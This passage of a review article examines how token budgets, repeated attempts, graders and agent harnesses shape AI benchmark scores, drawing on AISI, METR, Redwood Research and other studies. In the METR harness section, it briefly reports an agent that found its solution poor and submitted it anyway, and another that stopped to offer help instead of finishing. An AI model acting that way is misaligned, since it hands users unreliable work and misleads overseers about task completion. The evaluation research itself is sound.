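Whether oracle feedback is realistic depends on the task. An attacker finds out whether a stolen password works, and a mathematician can run a proof checker. A doctor with a difficult case has no evaluator to report that the first four diagnoses were wrong. For questions like those in Humanity's Last Exam, the score of nearly 50 per cent with feedback is therefore a poor guide to how often a user would get a correct answer.

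Even the score of about 33 per cent without feedback is too high, because the cumulative curve counts any correct submission, although the agent doesn't know which one is right. When the researchers scored these runs by the first or last submission instead, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. On SWE-Bench Pro, models tended to keep a correct solution once they had one. A small pilot suggested that a language model could recover much of the difference on some benchmarks by choosing among the submissions.

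### Reach, efficiency and reliability

A newer model can outscore an older one by solving new tasks, by using fewer tokens on the same tasks, or by succeeding more often on tasks that both can sometimes solve. McFadyen and colleagues measured these separately:

- Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs.
- Efficiency is the number of output tokens it needs for a task within its reach.
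- Reliability is the share of its runs that succeed on those tasks.

The table shows the estimated change from the oldest model to the newest on a task of average difficulty. The estimates come from regressions on release date and task difficulty, fitted for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Reach (points) | Output tokens per solved task | Reliability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63.1 | No clear change | +60.5 |
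| Cyber CTFs | +48.8 | −75% | +21.8 |
| Terminal-Bench | +24.8 | −33% | +14.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +18.8 | No clear change | +22.3 |
| HealthBench | +9.7 | −49% | No clear change |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +3.5 | −19% | +10.2 |

The researchers conclude that progress came mainly from reach and reliability. That fits most of the table but understates the efficiency gain on the cyber tasks, where the newest model needed about a quarter as many tokens as the oldest. Newer models also solve harder tasks, which can hide some of their gains in efficiency. On the 27 cyber tasks that every model could solve, the newest still needed about 40 per cent as many tokens as the oldest.

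A fixed token budget can understate newer models by an increasing amount. Their additional successes are on harder tasks, which tend to take more tokens, so a low limit excludes those successes first. Suppose an older model solves 20 per cent of tasks with 1 million tokens and 25 per cent with 10 million, while a newer one solves 30 and 50 per cent. The newer model leads by 10 points at the smaller budget and by 25 at the larger one.

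The evidence for this pattern varies by benchmark. Once a model had begun to solve tasks, the slope of its curve correlated strongly with its release date on the cyber tasks (a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match), fairly strongly on FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench (0.60 on both), and hardly at all on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench. A low budget therefore doesn't always disadvantage the newer model, and an evaluator has to measure the curves to know whether it does. AISI also reports in its post that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the test.

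### Longer tasks and cyberattacks

AISI had noticed the effect of budgets in cybersecurity before the wider study. It worked with Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, on *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Recent models could make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically set, while older models gained less. About 8 per cent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

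Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 per cent with 50 million. That is only about 5 points per doubling, but the full increase could move a model across a threshold in a risk assessment. At AISI's limit, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60, which a well-funded attacker could easily afford. An evaluator pays more, because measuring a success rate takes many tasks and several runs of each.

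The study had too few runs to estimate success rates precisely, and it couldn't fully separate the model's contribution from the harness's. It does suggest a practical way to choose a budget, which Irregular proposed, based on the cost per success. This is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It is high when the limit is too low for most runs to finish, falls as the limit rises, and climbs again once most of the extra money goes to runs that can no longer succeed.

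A model can fail a task because its token limit is too low, as results on The Last Ones show. Folkerts and colleagues at AISI and Irregular introduced this test of multi-step attacks in 2026. The agent has to steal credentials, move between machines and extract data from a protected database, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. By July 2026, no model AISI had tested had completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. Folkerts and colleagues, quoted in *metrics of model ability*, think that newer models use tokens more efficiently and are better at the specialist parts of the work.

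The time a human needs for a task predicts fairly well how many tokens an agent needs, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI took 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cyber tasks and found the successful run that used the fewest tokens for each. It describes the tokens needed as roughly proportional to human time, with a fitted exponent of 0.7 to 1.0. Its rounded figures look steeper, with thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one.

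The token limit therefore affects the time horizon, the length of task an agent is predicted to complete at a given success rate. AISI estimates horizons for 80 per cent success on its cyber tasks. For one recent model, the horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. At the frontier, it rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. The upward trend in horizons across models released over the previous year was also about 60 per cent steeper with the larger budget.

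The figures for long horizons are the least certain, because AISI has only a few human times for its six longest tasks. But it is hard to dispute that a higher compute limit raises the figures, since raising the limit on the same runs can only add successes.

### One long run or many short ones

An evaluator with 10 million tokens can give them all to one run or divide them among ten. Let $q(b)$ be the chance that a run succeeds within $b$ tokens. Dividing a total budget $B$ equally among $k$ independent runs gives

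$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\bigl(1-q(B/k)\bigr)^k.$$

If a task needs at least 2 million tokens, ten runs of 1 million will all fail. But if an agent usually commits to one approach in its first 100,000 tokens and never reconsiders, ten fresh starts are much more likely to succeed than one long run.

In practice, evaluators estimate pass@k from a limited number of recorded runs. If $c$ of $n$ runs succeeded, the standard estimator, which *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also uses, is

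$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k}=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom nk.$$

The pass@$k$ estimate for a task is the chance that $k$ runs drawn at random from $n$ runs include at least one success. With 2 successes in 10 runs, pass@5 is $1-56/252$, or 78 per cent. When $k$ equals $n$, the estimate is 100 per cent if any run succeeded and 0 otherwise, so a single lucky run can raise it from 0 to 100 per cent.

McFadyen and colleagues compared one run with ten shorter ones that used the same total budget. The last column shows the total budget at which ten runs became the better choice.

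| Benchmark | One run | Ten runs | Ten runs are better from about |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 tokens |
| Terminal-Bench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million tokens |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million tokens |

Short runs work well for questions that an agent can answer without doing much first. In the software, mathematics and command-line tasks, the agent has to build up files and partial results, and it must repeat that work in every new run. Restarting helped newer models less. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten runs than with one.

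The HealthBench gain may be partly an artefact of grading. The benchmark scores each answer between 0 and 1, and for this comparison the researchers counted 0.38 or more as a success. The grader was GPT-4o-mini, whose scores differed from the consensus of two stronger models by almost zero on average, with a standard deviation of 0.24. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such symmetric errors cancel out, which is true of an average, but pass@10 requires only one success in ten runs, so a single error in the model's favour can be enough. With errors of that size, an answer that deserved a score 0.1 below the threshold would pass about a third of the time. If the errors were independent, at least one of ten such answers would pass 98 per cent of the time. However, the researchers found that errors tended to cluster on the same questions, which reduces the effect.

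Grading is a much smaller problem on Humanity's Last Exam, where GPT-4o-mini accepted only 1 of 2,186 wrong submissions.

### When counting any correct answer overstates the result

Interest in repeated attempts grew after *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested them on a much larger scale. With one attempt per task, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9 per cent of SWE-bench Lite. With 250 attempts, it solved 56 per cent of tasks at least once, compared with 43 per cent for the best single-attempt result at the time. Pass@k, which the paper calls coverage, often rose steadily as the number of attempts increased over four orders of magnitude.

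However, a user receives only one answer, which has to be selected from the samples. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) defines the generation-verification gap as pass@k minus the success rate after selection. The gap can be very large. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 98 per cent coverage on a set of mathematics problems, but its most common answer was correct only about 43 per cent of the time. Adding more judges may not close the gap, because they tend to make the same mistakes. On another set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were judged correct by at least six of eight language models.

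Iyengar proves a limit on how much a verifier's errors can lower the score, which is useful when the number of attempts is small. If a verifier accepts every correct answer and a fraction $f$ of the wrong ones, choosing at random among the accepted answers from $N$ attempts scores at most $Nf$ below pass@N. With ten attempts and a verifier that accepts 1 in 200 wrong answers, the difference is at most 5 percentage points. With 250 attempts and the same verifier, the limit is above 100 points, so it guarantees nothing.

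Selection also takes compute, and a poor method can waste it. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five inexpensive models in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* and counted every model call toward the budget. On 100 programming problems, writing two programs and keeping the one that passed more of the public examples produced a total of 31 improvements over a single attempt and no losses across the five models. Writing three programs and asking the model to pick one used more compute and lowered the average score by 8.6 points.

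Much of that loss came from runs in which the model did not name a choice. Keeping the first available program in those cases turned the loss into a gain of 3.6 points with the same compute. Using the public examples to choose from the same three programs gave 453 correct submissions out of 500, compared with 376 when the model chose.

Repeated attempts also require that the agent can start again from a clean state. A test environment can be reset, but a second attempt cannot unsend an email or restore a customer's deleted records. Yang and colleagues therefore allowed only one execution per task in AppWorld, the test of using everyday apps, and used the extra compute for planning or review. Having DeepSeek V4.1 Flash review its work after every two steps cost 50 per cent more and lowered its success rate from 48.7 to 34.4 per cent. When actions cannot be undone, a success rate from single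 runs is closer than pass@k to what a user would get.

More compute didn't make up for a weaker model. On mathematics, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rose from 76.7 to 86.7 per cent when it wrote three answers and chose one, which cost $0.18 per problem. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95.0 per cent with a single answer, which cost $0.10.

### Does recent progress come from higher spending?

If more compute raises scores, some of the progress in published results could come from developers and evaluators using more compute on each task. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that most of the gain from reasoning models came from this extra compute. He compares Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length, with an earlier version of Sonnet that he assumes was its starting point. He estimates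 how much better the newer model was with the same number of tokens and attributes the rest of its gain to longer reasoning.

| Test | Gain with equal tokens | Further gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

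On the first test, the longest reasoning used about 30 times as many tokens. Ord is concerned that someone must pay for the extra tokens every time the model is used, whereas a developer pays for training once.

Ord's calculation rests on one pair of models, and the shares depend on the order in which he counts the gains. As he says, the training taught the model to use long reasoning productively. The original model might have gained very little from 30 times as many tokens, in which case the 28 points needed both the training and the tokens. Gehring and colleagues found the same kind of interaction between training and execution feedback, which together added more than the sum of their separate gains. Ord's figures are best read as the share of the improvement that a user has to keep paying for.

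*Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, December 2025) extended the argument to agents. Ord divided the cost of a task at a model's 50 per cent time horizon by the length of that horizon to get an hourly cost comparable with a human's wage. Reading from a METR chart of horizon against spending, he put human software engineers at about $120 an hour. At their most economical, the models ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for OpenAI's o3. Near their maximum horizons they cost more, with GPT-5 at about $120 an hour and o3 at $350. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. If that continued, the best agents would be too expensive to use when they first reached a given horizon.

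Ord calls this moderate evidence, noting that the chart included few models, that his definition of where a curve levels off was somewhat arbitrary, and that the prices for OpenAI's models seemed to be estimates based on the older and more expensive o1.

*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replies that total spending can rise either because agents take on larger tasks or because they spend more relative to what a person would charge for the same task. Suppose one agent completes one-hour tasks for $3 and its successor completes ten-hour tasks for $30. Spending per task has grown tenfold, but both agents cost 2.5 per cent as much as a person paid $120 an hour. Agents would come closer to being uneconomical only if that percentage rose. The post illustrates its argument with invented data, so it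 does not establish why spending is rising in practice.

A follow-up on Redwood's blog tested this more directly, using METR's public data on individual runs. For recent models, successful runs on tasks close to each model's 50 per cent horizon cost about 3 per cent of what a person would cost, and this percentage had not risen from one frontier model to the next. When only runs costing less than 1/32 of the human price counted as successes, the horizon still doubled about every three months, almost as fast as without a cost limit.

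The follow-up also explains why Ord's figures are so much higher. His method uses the spending limit per task, and most runs stop well below that limit. Successes on tasks of four hours or more help raise the estimated 50 per cent horizon, so the limit has to be high enough to pay for them even when the horizon is under two hours. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, but Ord's method needs a limit of more than $10 to produce a horizon in that range.

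These cost estimates are imperfect because they convert token counts into money using average prices, and the runs that succeed may be the cheap ones. Including failed runs raised the cost of some reasoning models, such as o1 and o3, but didn't produce an upward trend. AISI's costs support the same conclusion. At Ord's wage, 14 hours of expert work costs $1,680, and the most expensive run in AISI's March study cost less than 4 per cent of that. The models behind the 14-hour horizon may have cost more per token, but they would have to cost many times more to approach the human price.

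On METR's tasks, Redwood Research makes the stronger argument about cost relative to human labour, though Ord is right that spending per task has risen. Gundlach and colleagues, quoted in *metrics of model ability*, similarly find that a given level of performance becomes much cheaper over time while the best available performance keeps getting more expensive. The dispute is less settled for work much longer than METR's tasks. In MirrorCode, agents rebuild existing programs from scratch, and AISI notes that one model used up to a billion tokens to make progress on work that would have taken an engineer weeks.

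## How much does a score depend on the harness?

AISI ran every model in its large comparison in one simple harness, so the results don't show how the same models would have done with other tools or prompts. Leaderboards often mix harnesses, so a gap between two models' scores may be partly due to their harnesses. Experiments that change the harness and keep the model's weights fixed have found score differences ranging from almost zero to more than 40 percentage points.

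### What a harness can change

The choice of tools can matter little, because a capable model finds another way to do most jobs. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, removed the file-editing tools from Claude Code in one test and the shell in another. In both tests, Claude Opus 5 stayed within one task of its usual score of 35 or 36 out of 45 hard software tasks.

How the harness cuts and stores tool output matters more when context space is short. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) gave a coding agent a context window of only 20,480 tokens and 480 seconds per attempt. One version of the harness kept the whole conversation. The other shortened old tool results as the window filled and intervened when the agent repeated itself or stalled. With the second version, complete solutions rose from 43 to 72 out of 169, and three other models also improved. Many current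 models have windows ten times as large, so they would run short of space only on much longer tasks.

Keeping more in the context can also lower an agent's score. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026), agents worked through seven tutorial mazes before a test maze, all in one run. The tutorials lowered GPT-5.5's average score in all four comparisons, but raised the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol's score in three out of four.

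A harness can also make the agent check its work before finishing, which carries the same risk as other self-correction. Finally, training may have adapted a model to one harness. Thangarajah and colleagues, cited by Liu and Han, found that models fine-tuned on trajectories from one harness lost up to 29 points when moved to another.

### Spurious failures and added ability

Suppose an agent finds a correct solution to a share $u$ of the tasks, and the harness or the grader then loses a share $v$ of those solutions, for example because the answer is in the wrong format. The measured score is

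$$s=u(1-v).$$

With $u=0.6$ and $v=0.2$, the score is 48 per cent. Fixing the format problem raises it to 60 per cent, although the agent solves the same tasks as before. A harness that helped the agent find more solutions could also reach 60 per cent by raising $u$ to 0.75, with $v$ still at 0.2. Only the second change adds ability, so a reader can't tell from the score alone whether ability has improved.

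Inspecting failed runs can often show whether the harness lowered a score. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) graded whatever code existed when a 20-minute limit cancelled a run, and found a correct solution in 22 of 81 such cases. Faulty connections between harness and benchmark can lower a score far more. In a study by Zheng and colleagues, cited by Liu and Han, one harness scored 19.1 per cent with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4 per cent with the full one.

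Some cases are harder to classify. The open-source harness OpenCode does not ask the model to continue when a response hits the output limit. With Qwen3.8-27B, this ended 34 of Liu and Han's runs, 33 of which failed. Liu and Han count this as a real harness effect, which is right when measuring how well the product works, but the failures are spurious when measuring what the model can do.

### Small average differences in coding

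Companies put a lot of work into their coding harnesses, so an evaluator's plain harness may understate what their models can do. In February 2026 METR tested this on its time-horizon measurements. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in a ReAct harness, with a budget of 8 million tokens. It ran GPT-5 in Codex and in METR's own Triframe, with a budget of 16 million. Before each action, Triframe uses one call to the model to get advice, several to propose actions and others to rate the proposals.

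METR then recalculated the time horizons many times on resampled data. Claude Code had a longer horizon than ReAct in 50.7 per cent of the samples, about what chance would give. Codex had a longer horizon than Triframe in only 14.5 per cent, which favours Triframe but is not statistically significant. Quadrupling the budget for Claude Code barely changed its result.

The transcripts suggest that the products had no advantage because people mostly use them interactively, and these runs had no user. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help instead of continuing to work. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code followed a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway, which a user would have objected to.

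These percentages measure how often one harness came out ahead, not by how much. METR also used GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, which might work better with Codex. METR doubts that switching models would more than double the horizon, but even a doubling would equal about three months of progress at the rate Redwood Research found in METR's data.

Very simple harnesses also do well on SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench runs models in the minimal harness mini-SWE-agent to compare them on equal terms. On 1 September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard, which uses that harness, listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0 per cent, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2. These tasks evidently don't need an elaborate harness, but one could add at most three points to the top score, so the benchmark can no longer show whether a better harness would help with harder work.

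Liu and Han repeated runs of the same model in the same harness, a control that most comparisons lack. They tested seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness changed the outcome of 13 per cent of tasks at the median, the same as repeating the run. Changing the model changed the outcome of 26 per cent. Four of the models also attempted the rest of the benchmark, and the table shows the percentage they solved. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash attempted these tasks twice in every harness, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B did so twice in mini-SWE-agent.

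| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.1 | 93.1 | 93.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, first run | 82.7 | 82.7 | 82.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, second run | 84.0 | 80.9 | 84.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 78.2 | 79.3 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 69.7 | 71.5, 70.3 | 66.6 |

The DeepSeek rows show how a false harness effect can arise. In the first run, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode. That difference was statistically significant, so anyone with only the second run would have reported a harness effect.

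OpenCode's deficit with Qwen3.8-27B is large enough to take seriously, and the cut-off responses probably explain part of it. On the 73 tasks where responses had been cut off, a higher output limit raised successful runs from 86 to 99 out of 146, but this increase is only suggestive, not significant. On the hardest tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, so a ranking of harnesses based on one model can be wrong for another.

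Harnesses differed more in cost than in score. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost three to four times as much per task as OpenCode, with no detectable gain in score. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) similarly reports that, with the same model, scores differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses, but tokens per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40.

Arjmandi compared vendors' own harnesses with a neutral one, deepagents, on 80 private tasks with two runs each, and found similar average scores. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 48.8 per cent in Anthropic's harness and 50.0 in the neutral one, while GPT-5.5 scored 55.6 in OpenAI's and 54.4 in the neutral one. The study is small, and the 95 per cent interval for the difference for Opus runs from 10 points worse to 7.5 points better with Anthropic's harness.

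### Large differences on other tasks

GAIA tests general assistants with questions that require searching the web, reading files and combining facts. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three harnesses on 139 questions from the two easier levels, with three attempts at each question. The first harness was a standard ReAct loop. In the second, the model took turns planning, acting, and judging whether the answer was finished. In the third, the model wrote a full plan without tools and then carried it out from a fresh prompt. The table gives the percentage correct on the 86 Level 2 questions.

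| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Planner, then executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |

The 28-point gap for Opus excludes runs that ended because of a fault involving an error code from Anthropic's servers. The fault affected 314 runs across both levels, all with Claude models in the two planning harnesses. Counting those runs as failures halves the gap to 14 points. Excluding them may inflate the planning harnesses' scores, because at least some were long enough for compaction to have removed earlier web addresses, and long runs are probably on harder questions.

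The ReAct harness also had different tools, with a web browser in place of a search tool and no text editor. The two planning harnesses had identical tools, and Opus's scores on them differed by only 1 to 4 points, so most of the Opus gap could come from the tools rather than the loop. Tools can't explain the gaps for every model, though, because with the same tools Haiku scored 26 points higher with a rater than with a fixed plan, and Gemini scored 11 points lower.

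Starace had switched off the models' extended reasoning, so the planning harnesses may have done work the models would normally do themselves. Liu and Han found a related effect in coding, where turning off reasoning lowered Qwen3.6's score by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but slightly raised it in the two larger harnesses.

A single instruction can also change the score. Rodionov built an agent on Codex and tested it on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of visual games whose rules the player has to discover. The baseline prompt told the agent to continue until it had completed the task. The alternative told it to stop and report whenever it was unsure. When it stopped, a script reminded it of the goal and told it to carry on, without giving any advice about the game.

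Two further versions were specific to ARC-AGI-3. In one, the script restarted the game after each loss instead of leaving this to the agent. The other was an older specialised harness that also organised the observations by level and required a written account of the game's rules. Neither supplied new facts about the games. The table shows the average score on 25 games. The score combines levels completed with how few actions the agent needed compared with people. The figures in brackets show token use in millions, weighted roughly by price.

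| Model and reasoning effort | Baseline | Stop and report | With scripted restarts | Specialised harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6 (9.4) | 34.9 (14.2) | 45.9 (42.2) | 53.2 (64.1) |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5 (16.1) | 52.4 (20.2) | 61.4 (45.5) | 71.1 (63.6) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.8 (16.3) | 77.3 (16.6) | 84.6 (18.4) | 92.2 (27.0) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 89.6 (15.3) | 91.0 (18.0) | 93.3 (18.9) | 97.9 (26.3) |

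The new instruction added between 1.4 and 7.3 points. It also raised the average score by up to 5.2 points in seven of eight comparisons on AGI Maze, a set of 106 labyrinths that Rodionov had not used to choose the instruction. On Terminal-Bench, the changes ranged from −1.5 to +2.3 points. Most averages come from three runs of the whole set and some from two, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

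*AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gain. It tested harnesses that strong models wrote for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini, on four benchmarks about what characters in a story believe or want. The model writing the harness saw 195 labelled examples and could revise its work without limit. GPT-5.4-mini then used the finished harness to answer 3,900 questions. Without a harness, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 0.488 and the larger GPT-5.4 scored 0.619. GPT-5.4-mini's mean score across 57 harnesses was 0.763. The best harness, written by GPT-5.5, raised its score to 0.912, a gain of 0.423 over GPT-5.4-mini alone.

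The score of 0.912 measures the complete system, not GPT-5.4-mini's hidden ability. In that run, ordinary code and fixed rules answered about 86 per cent of the questions. Another harness, written by Claude Opus 4.7, answered practically all of them this way and scored 0.879. Many of the questions follow regular patterns, and the builders wrote programs that exploit them. Both scores therefore reflect the ability of the model that wrote the code more than that of the model nominally taking the test.

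Harnesses that GPT-5.4-mini wrote for its own use raised its score by 0.17 to 0.22 on average. All 57 harnesses forced answers into the expected format, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from avoiding failures caused only by formatting.

### Why the results disagree

The harness's effect on a score depends a good deal on the type of task. A coding agent with a shell can write most of the tools it lacks, and it gets useful feedback from running code in almost any harness. Harnesses made more difference when they supplied a procedure that the agent did not adopt by itself, a different way of searching the web, or a program that answered the questions outright. The effect also varied among coding tasks. In Arjmandi's study, Opus did 9.0 points worse in Anthropic's harness on 61 tasks from real projects and 23.7 points better on 19 programming-contest problems. Arjmandi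 divided the tasks after seeing the results, so this difference needs a fresh test.

The same five builders raised GPT-5.4-mini's score by 0.262 on average and the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash's by 0.110, and they lowered Gemini's score in 9 of 20 combinations of builder and benchmark. This difference may not mean that stronger models need less help. Qian and colleagues attribute it to headroom, the distance between the original score and a perfect one, which had a correlation of 0.75 with the gain. Some of that correlation is automatic, since a lower starting score increases both the headroom and the possible gain.

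The GAIA results fit the idea that the gap between harnesses depends on a model's room for improvement better than the idea that it depends on the model's strength. Without the faulty runs, Opus had the smallest gap of the three Claude models on the easier questions, at 3 points, and the largest on the harder ones. On ARC-AGI-3, the specialised harness added 25.6 points to the weakest configuration and 8.3 to the strongest, but it removed about 35 per cent of the weakest configuration's shortfall from a perfect score and 79 per cent of the strongest's. Whether harnesses matter less as models improve therefore depends partly on whether one reports the points gained or the share of the shortfall removed.

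Training with a particular harness seems to matter for some fine-tuned models, given the 29-point loss, but there is little sign of this in the leading companies' models. On Liu and Han's larger set of tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 2 points higher in Claude Code than in other harnesses, and it did no better there on the hardest ones. Companies may have trained these models with so many harnesses that none is unfamiliar, but they publish too little about their training to confirm this.

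Extra inference is a serious alternative explanation for the ARC-AGI-3 results. In all four configurations, each harness that scored higher also cost more. Rodionov cautions that the experiments don't separate the effect of better procedures from that of additional or differently used inference. The higher cost doesn't prove that spending caused the gain, though, because an agent that reaches later levels has more of the game to play, which can itself raise the cost.

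The specialised harness looks less impressive when compared with the baseline prompt at a higher effort setting. GPT-5.5 scored 53.2 with the harness at high effort, at a cost of 64.1 million, and 50.5 with the baseline prompt at extra-high effort, at a cost of 16.1 million. An evaluator could have obtained most of the improvement by raising the effort setting alone.

Extra inference can't explain why the planning harnesses usually outscored the ReAct loop on GAIA. At Level 2, the ReAct loop averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with about 9 and 6 for the two planning harnesses, and it produced more output tokens.

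### Safety benchmarks and answer format

A harness can also alter a score by changing the question. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on benchmarks for bias, truthfulness, flattery of the user's opinions and appropriate refusal. Each model answered directly and through three harnesses, producing 60,112 scored answers. A ReAct loop and a harness with a second model call acting as critic each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as negligible.

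The remaining harness, called map-reduce, lowered the score by 7.3 points. It splits a question into parts, sends them to separate model calls and combines the replies. Most of the benchmarks are multiple choice, but the splitting usually dropped the answer options, so the model had to answer open-ended questions in the separate calls.

Gringras then varied the format directly, asking five models the same questions in multiple-choice and open form. Scores differed by roughly 5 to 20 points on most of the benchmarks. Grading may explain part of the difference, because a model judged the open answers while software extracted the multiple-choice ones. With the format held constant, a harness that passed on the whole question made almost no difference. In multiple-choice form, the models gave 772 acceptable answers out of 1,100 both with and without the harness. In open form, they gave 837 with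 it and 843 without it.

The effect on individual models can be large even when the average is small. On the flattery questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The study also tested answers to questions rather than actions. The ReAct agents had only a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad, and used a tool in about a quarter of their runs, so the result is weak evidence about an agent with access to someone's files or email.

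### What a comparison has to hold fixed

Even when every model uses the same harness, the choice of harness can change which one scores higher. In Starace's Level 2 results, GPT-5.5 leads Opus 4.7 by 21 points when both use ReAct, but Opus leads by 6 when both use the planner, actor and rater. When each model uses its best harness, Opus leads by less than 2 points.

What an evaluator should hold fixed depends on the question. A company that has already chosen its harness should test every model in that one. Someone asking what the models are capable of needs good elicitation, which means getting each model to show its best performance. This requires trying several harnesses, spending similar effort on each model, and choosing the harness using tasks that don't count toward the final score. If code in the harness can produce an answer without the model, the evaluator should report how often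 that happened.

To measure the effect of the harness, an evaluator has to keep the model version, reasoning effort, tasks, answer format and grader the same. Tools and network access should also match, unless they are the part of the harness under test. In Liu and Han's early runs with web access, 71 per cent of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts fetched the published fix from GitHub, which would have hidden any effect of the harness. One harness may use several times as many tokens as another for the same work, so a single token or time limit may suit only one of them. Evaluators can avoid this problem by reporting scores at several limits.

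When several parts of an evaluation setup change at once, it is impossible to tell which one changed the score. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page recorded a major upgrade to the harness, the test environments and the token limits. The same models scored significantly higher after the upgrade. Epoch AI sensibly re-ran key models and stopped showing the old results by default, but we cannot tell how much each of the three changes contributed to the improvement.

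A comparison also needs repeated runs and enough tasks. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. With 445 tasks, it would detect a difference of about 5 points 80% of the time.

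## How are agent runs turned into a single measure of capability?

A success rate means little without knowing how hard the tasks were, since 60 per cent on easy tasks can show less ability than 30 per cent on hard ones. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's time horizon, which accounts for difficulty by expressing performance as a length of task. An agent with a 50 per cent time horizon of four hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a human expert four hours.

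### From human times to a time horizon

METR describes its current procedure on the page where it publishes its estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It has five steps:

1. Professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity attempt each task against the clock, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the task's length, $h$. If two people succeed, one in 2 hours and one in 8, then $h=\sqrt{2\times 8}=4$ hours.
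2. METR tries the model on a small development set of tasks and chooses a harness.
3. The agent makes six independent runs at each task in a larger test set, and software scores each run.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the logarithm of task length.
5. The length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent is the time horizon, $H$.

The curve is a logistic function:

$$P=\frac{1}{1+\exp\bigl(-\beta(\log_2 H-\log_2 h)\bigr)}.$$

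$P$ is the predicted chance of success on a task of length $h$, and $\beta$ sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. Because of the logarithms, going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from eight to sixteen. With $H=4$ hours and $\beta=0.6$, the predictions are:

| Task length | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 77% | 65% | 50% | 35% | 23% |

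The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate $p$:

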